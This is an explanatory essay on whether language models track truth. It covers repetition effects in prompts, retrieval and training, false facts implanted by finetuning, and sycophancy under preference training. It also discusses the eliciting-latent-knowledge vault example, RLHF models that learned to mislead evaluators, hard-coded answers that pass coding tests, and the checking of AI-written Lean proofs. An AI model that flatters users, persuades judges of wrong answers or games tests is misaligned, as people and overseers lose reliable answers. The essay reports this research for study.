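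Nobody appears to have done this test. The closest work is *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which applies truth probes to false statements that people believed in a past era. Another probe separated statements that people of the era believed from ones they did not, and its direction was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. This suggests that models represent "people then believed this" separately from whatever the truth probe detects. But most modern text about an abandoned belief may well describe it as false, so a signal for present-day majority opinion would give the same result. According to the paper, its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

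Experiments with invented corpora could control exactly how often true and false answers appear. Krestnikov trained models on algebra in which most solutions followed a false rule, but he measured the probabilities of the models' answers rather than probing their activations. Ravfogel and colleagues used probes, but the correct attribute was always the most common one in their corpus.

Such a corpus would also need to contain other facts that depend on the disputed one. For example, most documents could give the wrong date for a solar eclipse, while tide tables elsewhere in the corpus fitted only the right date. Without such evidence, calling the minority's date "true" would be as arbitrary as choosing the true meaning of an operator in Joshi and colleagues' equations, and we couldn't expect any model to discover which date was right.

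## Does repetition change what a model treats as true?

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. A repeated claim can appear in a language model's training data or in its prompt, the text it receives in a conversation. Only training changes the model's parameters, or weights. A claim repeated in a prompt can affect the rest of that conversation, but the next conversation starts with the same parameters.

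### Repetition in a prompt

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, compared 1,000 people with 1,000 participants simulated by a version of GPT-3. They wrote 100 statements, such as "Harrison and Harrison Ltd make pipe organs". Each participant rated some statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful they were), and later rated a mixture of old and new ones. For GPT-3, both stages had to be in the same prompt, because otherwise nothing from the first would have carried over to the second. In both people and GPT-3, earlier exposure raised truth ratings, but only if the first rating had been for something other than truth. It did not raise ratings of interest, importance or sentiment.

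OpenAI has since retired that model, and newer ones don't all behave the same way. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, used the same 100 statements with four models. Each model played a social media user and saw five short feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. With different feeds, settings and repeat runs, this produced 336,000 ratings. The average differences between repeated and new statements were:

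| Rating | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

The two figures for GPT-5-nano's truth and importance ratings are not significantly different from zero.

The last three rows control for the mere exposure effect, the tendency to respond more favourably to anything familiar. Repetition apparently made Qwen rate everything higher. Its truth ratings rose by a full point, but its importance ratings rose even more, so the rise in truth ratings is not good evidence of a strong illusory truth effect. Llama shows a small effect specific to truth, since its other ratings fell.

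Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Gemma shows a clear illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose most. Their own regressions make this less certain. At the higher of two randomness settings, they describe how much repetition raised Gemma's truth rating of a statement whose average rating was *r* when new:

$$\text{rise}=0.868-0.365\,(r-4)$$

A new statement that Gemma rated 4 for truth, the middle of the scale, gained 0.87 points when repeated, and one rated 4 for importance gained 0.88. The average rise was larger for truth mostly because new statements started lower on truth than on importance, and low ratings rose more. Interest ratings rose much less, so the effect isn't completely general, but the evidence that it is specific to truth is weaker than the averages suggest.

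By the same formula, a statement rated 2 gained 1.6 points and a statement rated 6 gained 0.14. Repetition therefore raised ratings most for the claims that Gemma had rated least true. In people, repetition seems to have less effect on implausible claims than on ambiguous ones.

There is also less evidence than the number of ratings suggests. Each run was repeated three times, and the models gave practically identical ratings each time. The other posts in the feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, as much as the statements did. The experiment compared five appearances with none, so it can't show whether the first appearance matters most, as it does for people.

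### When retrieved documents repeat a claim

Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. These documents often contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which searches for 25% of ordinary factual questions returned contradictory evidence, even when the questions were unambiguous.

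*Whose Facts Win?* tested how repetition affects such disagreements. Its 13 open models saw tables that gave different values for some fact about an invented person, building or event. One table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user. The models generally favoured the government when each table appeared once. The researchers then added support for the social media version in three ways, and measured how far this shifted the models' preference:

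| Support for the social media version | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One table, naming two users | 6 |
| Two identical tables from two users | 34 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 |

The models were influenced much more by a second copy of the table than by a second user, although only the second user is extra evidence. Naming another user had little effect unless the table was also repeated, and repeating the table had nearly as much effect when the copy came from the same user as when it came from a different one. All 13 models preferred the social media version when its table appeared twice.

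Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced this effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Training one small model to answer the same way with and without repetition worked better. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the shift from 33 points to 7. The models had to choose an answer immediately in all these tests, so a model that first reasoned about the sources might do better.

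Paraphrases can have a similar effect. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected web documents on 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, then gave four models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answer. The models changed their answers on 63–68% of questions when the documents were different, and on 70–77% when they were paraphrases of a single document.

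Naphade takes this as evidence that models mistake repetition for consensus. That is plausible, but differences in the documents' quality could also explain the result. An AI judge rated 75% of the collected documents as weak, and ten paraphrases of a clear argument could be more persuasive than one clear argument and nine vague ones. Different documents also did better than paraphrases when the model had seen only one or two. A single document involves no repetition, so any gap at that point must have another cause, perhaps the paraphrasing itself.

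Repetition had less influence when the prompt already contained a document on each side. In Llama-3.1-70B, the largest open model tested, the effect of additional paraphrases shrank more than the effect of additional different documents. In some of the smaller models, paraphrases could still be more persuasive.

An extra copy of a document may change very little when no other document contradicts it. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes an experiment in which duplicating a retrieved document word for word did not change the overall correctness of answers. This fits the other results, since a model that already follows the only available document has no other answer to give up.

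Even recent models often answer from conflicting documents without telling the reader that the documents disagree. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B conflicting documents on 100 contested questions and broke their answers into separate claims. Depending on the model and instructions, 50–56% of the claims were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Asking for a balanced answer hardly changed that share.

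### Repetition in training

*Layer of Truth* is a study of what happens when developers continue to train a finished model on text that contains false claims. It defines a belief shift as the point at which a model's answers change from the correct one to a particular false one across several ways of asking. It also measures the strength of a belief by comparing the probabilities of the two answers:

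$$\Delta LL=\log P(\text{correct answer})-\log P(\text{false answer})$$

One question is what rubber object hockey players hit. If a model gives "puck" a probability of 0.6 and "ball" 0.1, the difference between their natural logarithms is 1.8. If the two probabilities are swapped, it is −1.8. The measure is biased against longer answers, such as "cluster headache" compared with "migraine", because each extra token lowers an answer's probability.

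The researchers used 52 well-known facts and four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. When 10% of the added text was false, the models gave the false answer to 21–28% of the questions. When 50% was false, most models did so more than 60% of the time, and when 90–100% was false, they did so 79–91% of the time. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The models also gave fewer ambiguous answers as the share of false text rose, so they were adopting the false claims rather than just becoming confused.

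Every mixture contained some false text, so some of the 21–28% may be mistakes that these small models would have made anyway. The design also can't separate the effect of the number of repetitions from the effect of their share of the text. Going from 10% to 50% false text multiplies the false examples by five and removes almost half of the others. If those others stated the correct answers, the models may have been responding to the ratio of false to correct examples, as one would expect from training that rewards matching the frequencies in a corpus.

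The format of a question can also affect whether a model's belief appears to have shifted. For the hockey question, the model already gave the wrong answer to some prompts when 10% of the added text was false, including one that asked it to complete a sentence. It answered the direct question correctly until all the added text was false. On a true-or-false version, it stopped saying "true" or "false" and began describing the task. A researcher who used only one format could have concluded that the belief was very fragile or very stable, depending on the format.

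The researchers also looked at which answer each layer of a model favoured. In one example, a model trained on false text still favoured the correct answer, "zebra", in its early layers, but switched to "okapi" from the ninth layer onwards. This suggests that some of the correct association survived the training, though two examples can't show how common that is.

### How deep the change goes

A model could learn to repeat a false claim without using it for anything else. Slocum and colleagues tested for this by giving 24 false facts of varying plausibility to Llama 3.3, either in the prompt or through further training. They then asked about consequences of each fact without mentioning the fact itself. For the claim about baking cakes at 450°F, for example, a model had to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Both methods often changed these indirect answers, so the models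 were doing more than repeating the claims.

When the claim was challenged, models that had it only in their prompt often abandoned it, while trained models mostly kept it. The researchers told the models that they had learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns, and the trained models sometimes argued for it in reply. Longer reasoning made little difference in a test with a different model, Qwen3-32B, which rarely changed its position partway through.

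Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were weaker. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. It is hard to say whether this model believes the law, because it met Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use but failed their standard of coherence.

The evidence from inside the models is mixed. Ordinary truth probes classified all but the most absurd false facts as true, whether they came from the prompt or from training. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to find any direction separating the implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five claims about earlier events. Detecting a falsehood this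 way doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the documents used to implant the false facts contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have detected that difference.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a clearer difference between prompts and training. They translated a model's intermediate activations into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words appeared much more than usual in an unmodified Qwen3-8B with a false claim in its prompt, but not in a model trained on that claim. The unmodified model also nearly always named the prompt as its source when it went along with a claim.

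This seems to conflict with the results from ordinary probes, which classified prompted falsehoods as true. The studies used different models, and their measurements may detect different things. A probe might detect which answer the model is about to give, while the word count might detect a conflict with what the model learned earlier. Sutradhar and Roger also took the word count while the unmodified model processed answers written by another model, so part of the count for "wrong" may have been a reaction to text the unmodified model would not have produced.

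Slocum and colleagues' results are only partly about repetition. Their documents gave detailed, consistent accounts of a world in which the claim was true, with explanations and consequences. The results show that a model can thoroughly absorb a false account, but not that repeating one bare sentence many times would have the same effect.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

*Layer of Truth* and Naphade both compare their results to the illusory truth effect. The comparison is a useful warning that repetition can change a model's answers without adding evidence, but the causes are probably different in people and in models.

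People probably mistake the ease of reading a repeated statement for a sign that it is true, and they often forget where they saw it. A model with two copies of a table in its prompt still has access to both copies and to the name of the user who posted them. It has the information it needs to discount the second copy, so forgetting the source can't explain its failure to do so.

Training leaves a lasting trace, which makes it more like memory. But Griffin and colleagues thought that testing a model after further training would be closer to asking people about facts they learned at school than to the standard experiment. That seems right. If a school replaced most of its textbooks with ones that called a puck a ball, we would say the pupils had learned what they were taught, not that familiarity had caused an illusion.

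The measurements also differ. Psychologists can measure how easily someone reads a statement separately from whether she believes it. In a language model, the closest equivalent of ease is probably how predictable the text is to the model, and *Layer of Truth* uses predictability to measure belief, by comparing the probability of one answer with that of another. Since training on a sentence is meant to make it more predictable, a change in this measure is weak evidence that the model has come to treat the claim as true in other ways. Truth ratings and questions about the claim's consequences are better evidence.

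The effects also differ in size. Repetition raised people's belief in implausible falsehoods only slightly in Shechter and Klauer's experiment, whereas training on mostly false text replaced the correct answer to at least 79% of the questions. No psychologist has exposed people to false text on a comparable scale, so the gap may reflect the amount of exposure more than any difference between people and models.

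### How repetition gets into a corpus

In a real corpus, nobody sets the share of false text. The simplest source of repetition is copying. Newspapers reprint the same agency report, and websites copy encyclopedia articles. Suppose that 70 of 100 documents blame knuckle cracking for arthritis, and that other sites copy one of those 70 documents 200 times. The myth's share of the documents rises from 70% to 90%, although the copies add no new evidence.

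Developers can remove many such copies by comparing the short sequences of words that two pages contain. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences in the two pages, their similarity is:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

*Layer of Truth* used a threshold of 0.8 to remove near-duplicates from its dataset. If two pages have 100 sequences each and share 90, their similarity is 90/110, or 0.82, so one is removed. If they share only 60, the similarity is 0.43 and both are kept. The method therefore works well on copies but keeps paraphrases. It should keep them, because two people who independently describe the same fact will also use different words.

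This matters for coordinated publishing, in which one organisation places a claim on many sites that appear to be independent. If the wording varies, removing duplicates won't reveal the common origin. *Layer of Truth* notes that the usual checks on new training data are designed mainly to catch spam, duplicates and toxic language, so subtler falsehoods can get through. *Whose Facts Win?* links its results to a 2024 report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, on repeated disinformation.

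How much this affects a model's answers probably depends on how many documents already cover the subject. The capital of France appears in so many that even a large campaign would be a tiny share of them. An obscure person or product may have only a few pages, and a handful of new ones could outnumber them. Retrieval is more vulnerable than training because a search returns only a few documents, and new pages can make up a larger share of those than of the whole corpus.

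Machine-written text makes varied wording cheap, and it can also feed a model's answers back into later corpora. Suppose that a model trained on the 70–30 corpus always gives the more common answer, and that half of the next corpus consists of pages it wrote. The myth's share becomes:

$$0.5\times 0.7+0.5\times 1=0.85$$

If the model instead drew its answers at random in proportion to the corpus, the share would stay at about 70%. If its developers had trained it to always answer that knuckle cracking is harmless, the share would fall to 35% and the true answer would become the more common one. Machine-written pages could therefore spread a correction as easily as a myth. The outcome depends on which answers the models produce after post-training and how many people publish them.

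## Does later training reward truth or approval?

In post-training, developers can reward a model for things other than predicting text, such as answers that people like or programs that work. What the model learns then depends on who or what judges its answers.

One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the scores determine the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

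$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Suppose ten raters compare two answers about knuckle cracking. Seven believe that it causes arthritis and choose the answer that agrees with them, while three choose the answer that it is harmless. To predict these choices, the reward model has to score the false answer 0.85 points higher, which is the natural logarithm of 7/3. If the language model originally gave the two answers equal probability, the best trade-off between score and penalty is:

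$$\frac{P(\text{false answer})}{P(\text{true answer})}=e^{0.85/\beta}$$

Here *β* is the strength of the penalty. With *β* = 1, the model gives the false answer 70% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. With *β* = 0.25, it does so 97% of the time. Training can therefore make the model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters chose.

### Agreeing with the user

A user's question often reveals what she already thinks, and a model can please her by agreeing, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* examined choices between pairs of answers that raters had made for the AI company Anthropic. It described each pair by 23 features and estimated how well each predicted the choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also preferred truthful answers, other things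 being equal, so the two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at three sets of human choices, including Anthropic's. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user:

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
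| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of this agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. The datasets differed most when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable 23.4 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, the preferred answer was slightly less agreeable on average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters have no general preference for flattery, and that their preference depends on who they are and what they are asked to do.

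That conclusion seems right, but a small preference can still have a large effect once developers train on it. Excluding ties, raters in Anthropic's data chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. In the calculation used for knuckles, with *β* at 0.25, that preference would grow to about 80%. The figure would probably be lower in real training, because the calculation assumes that the two answers differ only in how agreeable they are.

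Developers also use language models to judge answers against written criteria called rubrics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained on rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to produce this result, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that rubrics emphasising certain values can encourage sycophancy, but not that rubrics usually do.

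Adding a description of the user to the prompt, without any training, had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models. In all these tests, the AI grader decided which agreement was inappropriate. It matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples, so a difference of a few points is reliable only if the grader made similar mistakes in the conditions compared.

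### What the model knows and what a judge would conclude

More careful raters would reduce these problems, but even perfectly accurate ratings may not teach a model to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system has learned to predict what the vault's cameras will show, so its activations probably contain information about where the diamond is. Its owners want to train it to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

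Suppose they watch footage of 10,000 break-ins and correctly label each one "yes" or "no". A model that reports its own information about the diamond will match every label, and so will a model that predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude. Training therefore can't favour the first model for its accuracy. The two give different answers only if a thief takes the diamond and fools the cameras, perhaps by playing a recording of the diamond on its pedestal. The first model then answers "no" and the second answers "yes".

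Mistaken labels make training favour the model that predicts the owners' conclusions over the one that answers truthfully. If faked footage fooled the owners in 50 of the 10,000 cases, the truthful model gets 50 answers marked wrong, while the other gets none marked wrong.

To separate the two, the owners need cases where they know the answer but the footage is misleading. They could stage thefts with faked recordings and label them "no". That would rule out a model that predicts what somebody who sees only the footage would conclude, but not one that predicts what somebody who also knows about the staged thefts would conclude. The second model would still answer "yes" after a trick nobody had thought to stage.

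Christiano and colleagues also consider rewarding simpler or faster models, in the hope that reporting is easier than imitating a judge. But if the system represents the vault in a way that is very hard to translate into human terms, imitating a person could be easier. Their argument shows that the labels alone don't prevent training from producing an imitator, but not that training will produce one. Similarly, a corpus alone can't distinguish two worlds that would produce the same text.

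*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF (2024)* describes experiments in which language models answered questions and wrote programs. The researchers knew the right answers, but the human evaluators had to judge for themselves. After training with an ordinary, imperfect reward, the models persuaded evaluators more often when they were wrong than they had before training. The researchers then rewarded a model only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test, regardless of how persuasive it was. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, evaluators often chose "unsure" because the model had not been trained to explain its answers convincingly.

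This is good evidence that people can approve of wrong answers and reject correct ones. It is weaker evidence for the worry about the diamond, since a model can become more persuasive without having information that its answer is wrong. The models also date from 2024, and developers have changed their methods since.

### Training on what a model already knows

Another approach is to train a model on examples of accurate writing. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning (2025)* found that a model's own writing can work better for this than text by people who checked their facts, even if the model's writing contains more mistakes.

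The experiments used three models with about 7 billion parameters and three kinds of text: biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. For the biographies, one version of each model trained on the openings of Wikipedia articles. Other versions trained on biographies that the model had written itself. The researchers split these into separate claims and kept some of them, chosen in one of three ways. They kept claims at random, claims that the Wikipedia article supported, or claims that a probe on the model's activations classified as true. All the versions trained on about the same number of claims per person. The models then wrote about new people, and a program checked each claim against Wikipedia. The percentages of supported claims were:

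| Further training | Mistral | Gemma | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Own text, random claims | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Own text, claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Own text, claims that the probe accepts | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

The probe selected claims less accurately than the method that used Wikipedia, but its selection produced more accurate models. The program that selected the claims Wikipedia supports also scored the results, which if anything should have favoured the Wikipedia method.

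The researchers think familiarity explains this. For example, a Wikipedia article on an obscure chemist may give a birthplace and a thesis title that the model has never learned. Training the model to write them teaches it those two facts, but also teaches it to write birthplaces and thesis titles for chemists it has learned nothing about. If the training text contains only facts the model has already learned, training teaches it to leave out the ones it hasn't.

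Two other results support this explanation. Mistral's score rose from 54.9% to 66.9% when the researchers used the probe to choose which Wikipedia claims to train on, instead of taking the first ones in each article. Both sets came from Wikipedia, so accuracy can't easily explain the difference. The benefit of the probe was also generally largest for the people, plots and terms mentioned least often in a large public corpus. (The models' own training data were not available.)

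The probe may also work partly by selecting vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. For example, a claim that someone was a chemist is more likely to be true than a specific claim about her thesis. In a sample where the two methods disagreed, the claims that only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed.

The training also reduced the number of supported claims Mistral made. Before training, it made about 63 claims per biography, of which roughly 19 were supported and 44 were not. After training on its own text with the probe, it made about ten, of which eight were supported, and it declined to write 29% of the biographies. A reader who wants to trust each sentence would prefer the second model, but one who plans to check everything might prefer the first. Some of the improvement came from shorter training text alone, since even training on random claims raised Mistral's score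 to 53.4%.

The method also relied partly on outside information, because the researchers trained the probe on claims about 250 other people, labelled by comparing them with Wikipedia. It also can't teach a model anything the model doesn't know. If a model had learned from its corpus that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, the probe might well accept that claim, and further training would then reinforce it.

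### Checks that don't depend on opinion

Developers don't need anyone's opinion of an answer if they can check it another way. They can test code, for example, by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Passing shows only that the program works on those inputs. A program meant to sort any list will pass a test that uses three lists if the answers for those three are written into it. A model rewarded for passing would then get the reward without having done the task. OpenAI's audit of a coding benchmark similarly found tests that accepted incomplete work.

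A measured outcome is closer to the world than approval is. If a model proposes a stronger alloy, a laboratory can make it and stretch it until it breaks. But the test shows only how that sample behaved in that machine, and the alloy may behave differently in a bridge after twenty winters. The vault's cameras are measuring instruments too, and a model rewarded for what an instrument records can earn that reward by affecting the instrument.

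Forecasts need a scoring rule, because a single event can't show whether a 70% forecast was right. One common rule subtracts the forecast probability from 1 if the event happens and from 0 if it doesn't, then squares the result, so lower scores are better. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time. A model that always forecasts 70% has an average score of:

$$0.7\,(1-0.7)^2+0.3\,(0-0.7)^2=0.21$$

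If it forecasts 99% instead, its average score is 0.29. The rule rewards stating the right probability, unlike tests that reward guessing. But developers have to wait for the events, and somebody has to decide whether each one happened. People can disagree about whether a ceasefire held, for example.

Formal proofs come closest to certainty. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from the steps and rules before it. Training can therefore reward a model for a proof without any mathematician reading it. *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes a program built by OpenAI that learned to solve some high-school competition problems in Lean.

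### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. The proof checker Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of an argument with such an error, but a human reader can easily miss a wrong sign, especially with hundreds of manuscripts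 to read.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and nobody outside the company can estimate how often it is right without seeing the failures. Readers of scientific literature have the same difficulty when negative results stay unpublished.

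Even for the checked results, Lean certifies less than one might think. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof rested on a wrong factorisation:

$$x^3-x^2-x+1=(x-1)(x+1)^2$$

At *x* = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model found the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof based on that. Lean accepted the new proof, so the statement is true, but this did not check the original argument.

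Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published both a written proof and a Lean proof. One bound in the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding bound in Lean requires five. Another bound differs in both form and proof between the two versions. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the written proof is right, not that the written proof is wrong.

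According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch between the code and the written proof therefore matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a good deal to mathematicians who plan to reuse a step from the written proof.

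A person also has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means, though this is usually far less work than checking the whole proof. If a model translated "every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes" as a statement about even numbers below a thousand, Lean would accept a proof of that easier statement. Lean also can't show that a result is new or interesting. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

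Later in October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists but did not publish it. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Until then, outsiders had only OpenAI's word for the claim.

### Questions without a check

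Lean can check a mathematical proof, but no program can check the answers to most questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether Richard III had his nephews killed. A study of knuckle cracking would need to follow people for decades, and doctors would still have to interpret the X-rays. For such questions, developers have to rely on raters, AI judges or answer keys, all of which can be wrong.

Rewards for tasks with checkable answers might still help a model with other tasks. A model that has learned to find mistakes in its own proofs might notice when a claim about joints conflicts with something else it has learned. Or it might learn only to write proofs that Lean, a proof checker, accepts. Both models would earn the same rewards in mathematics, so developers would have to test them on questions about joints, using an answer key written by people.
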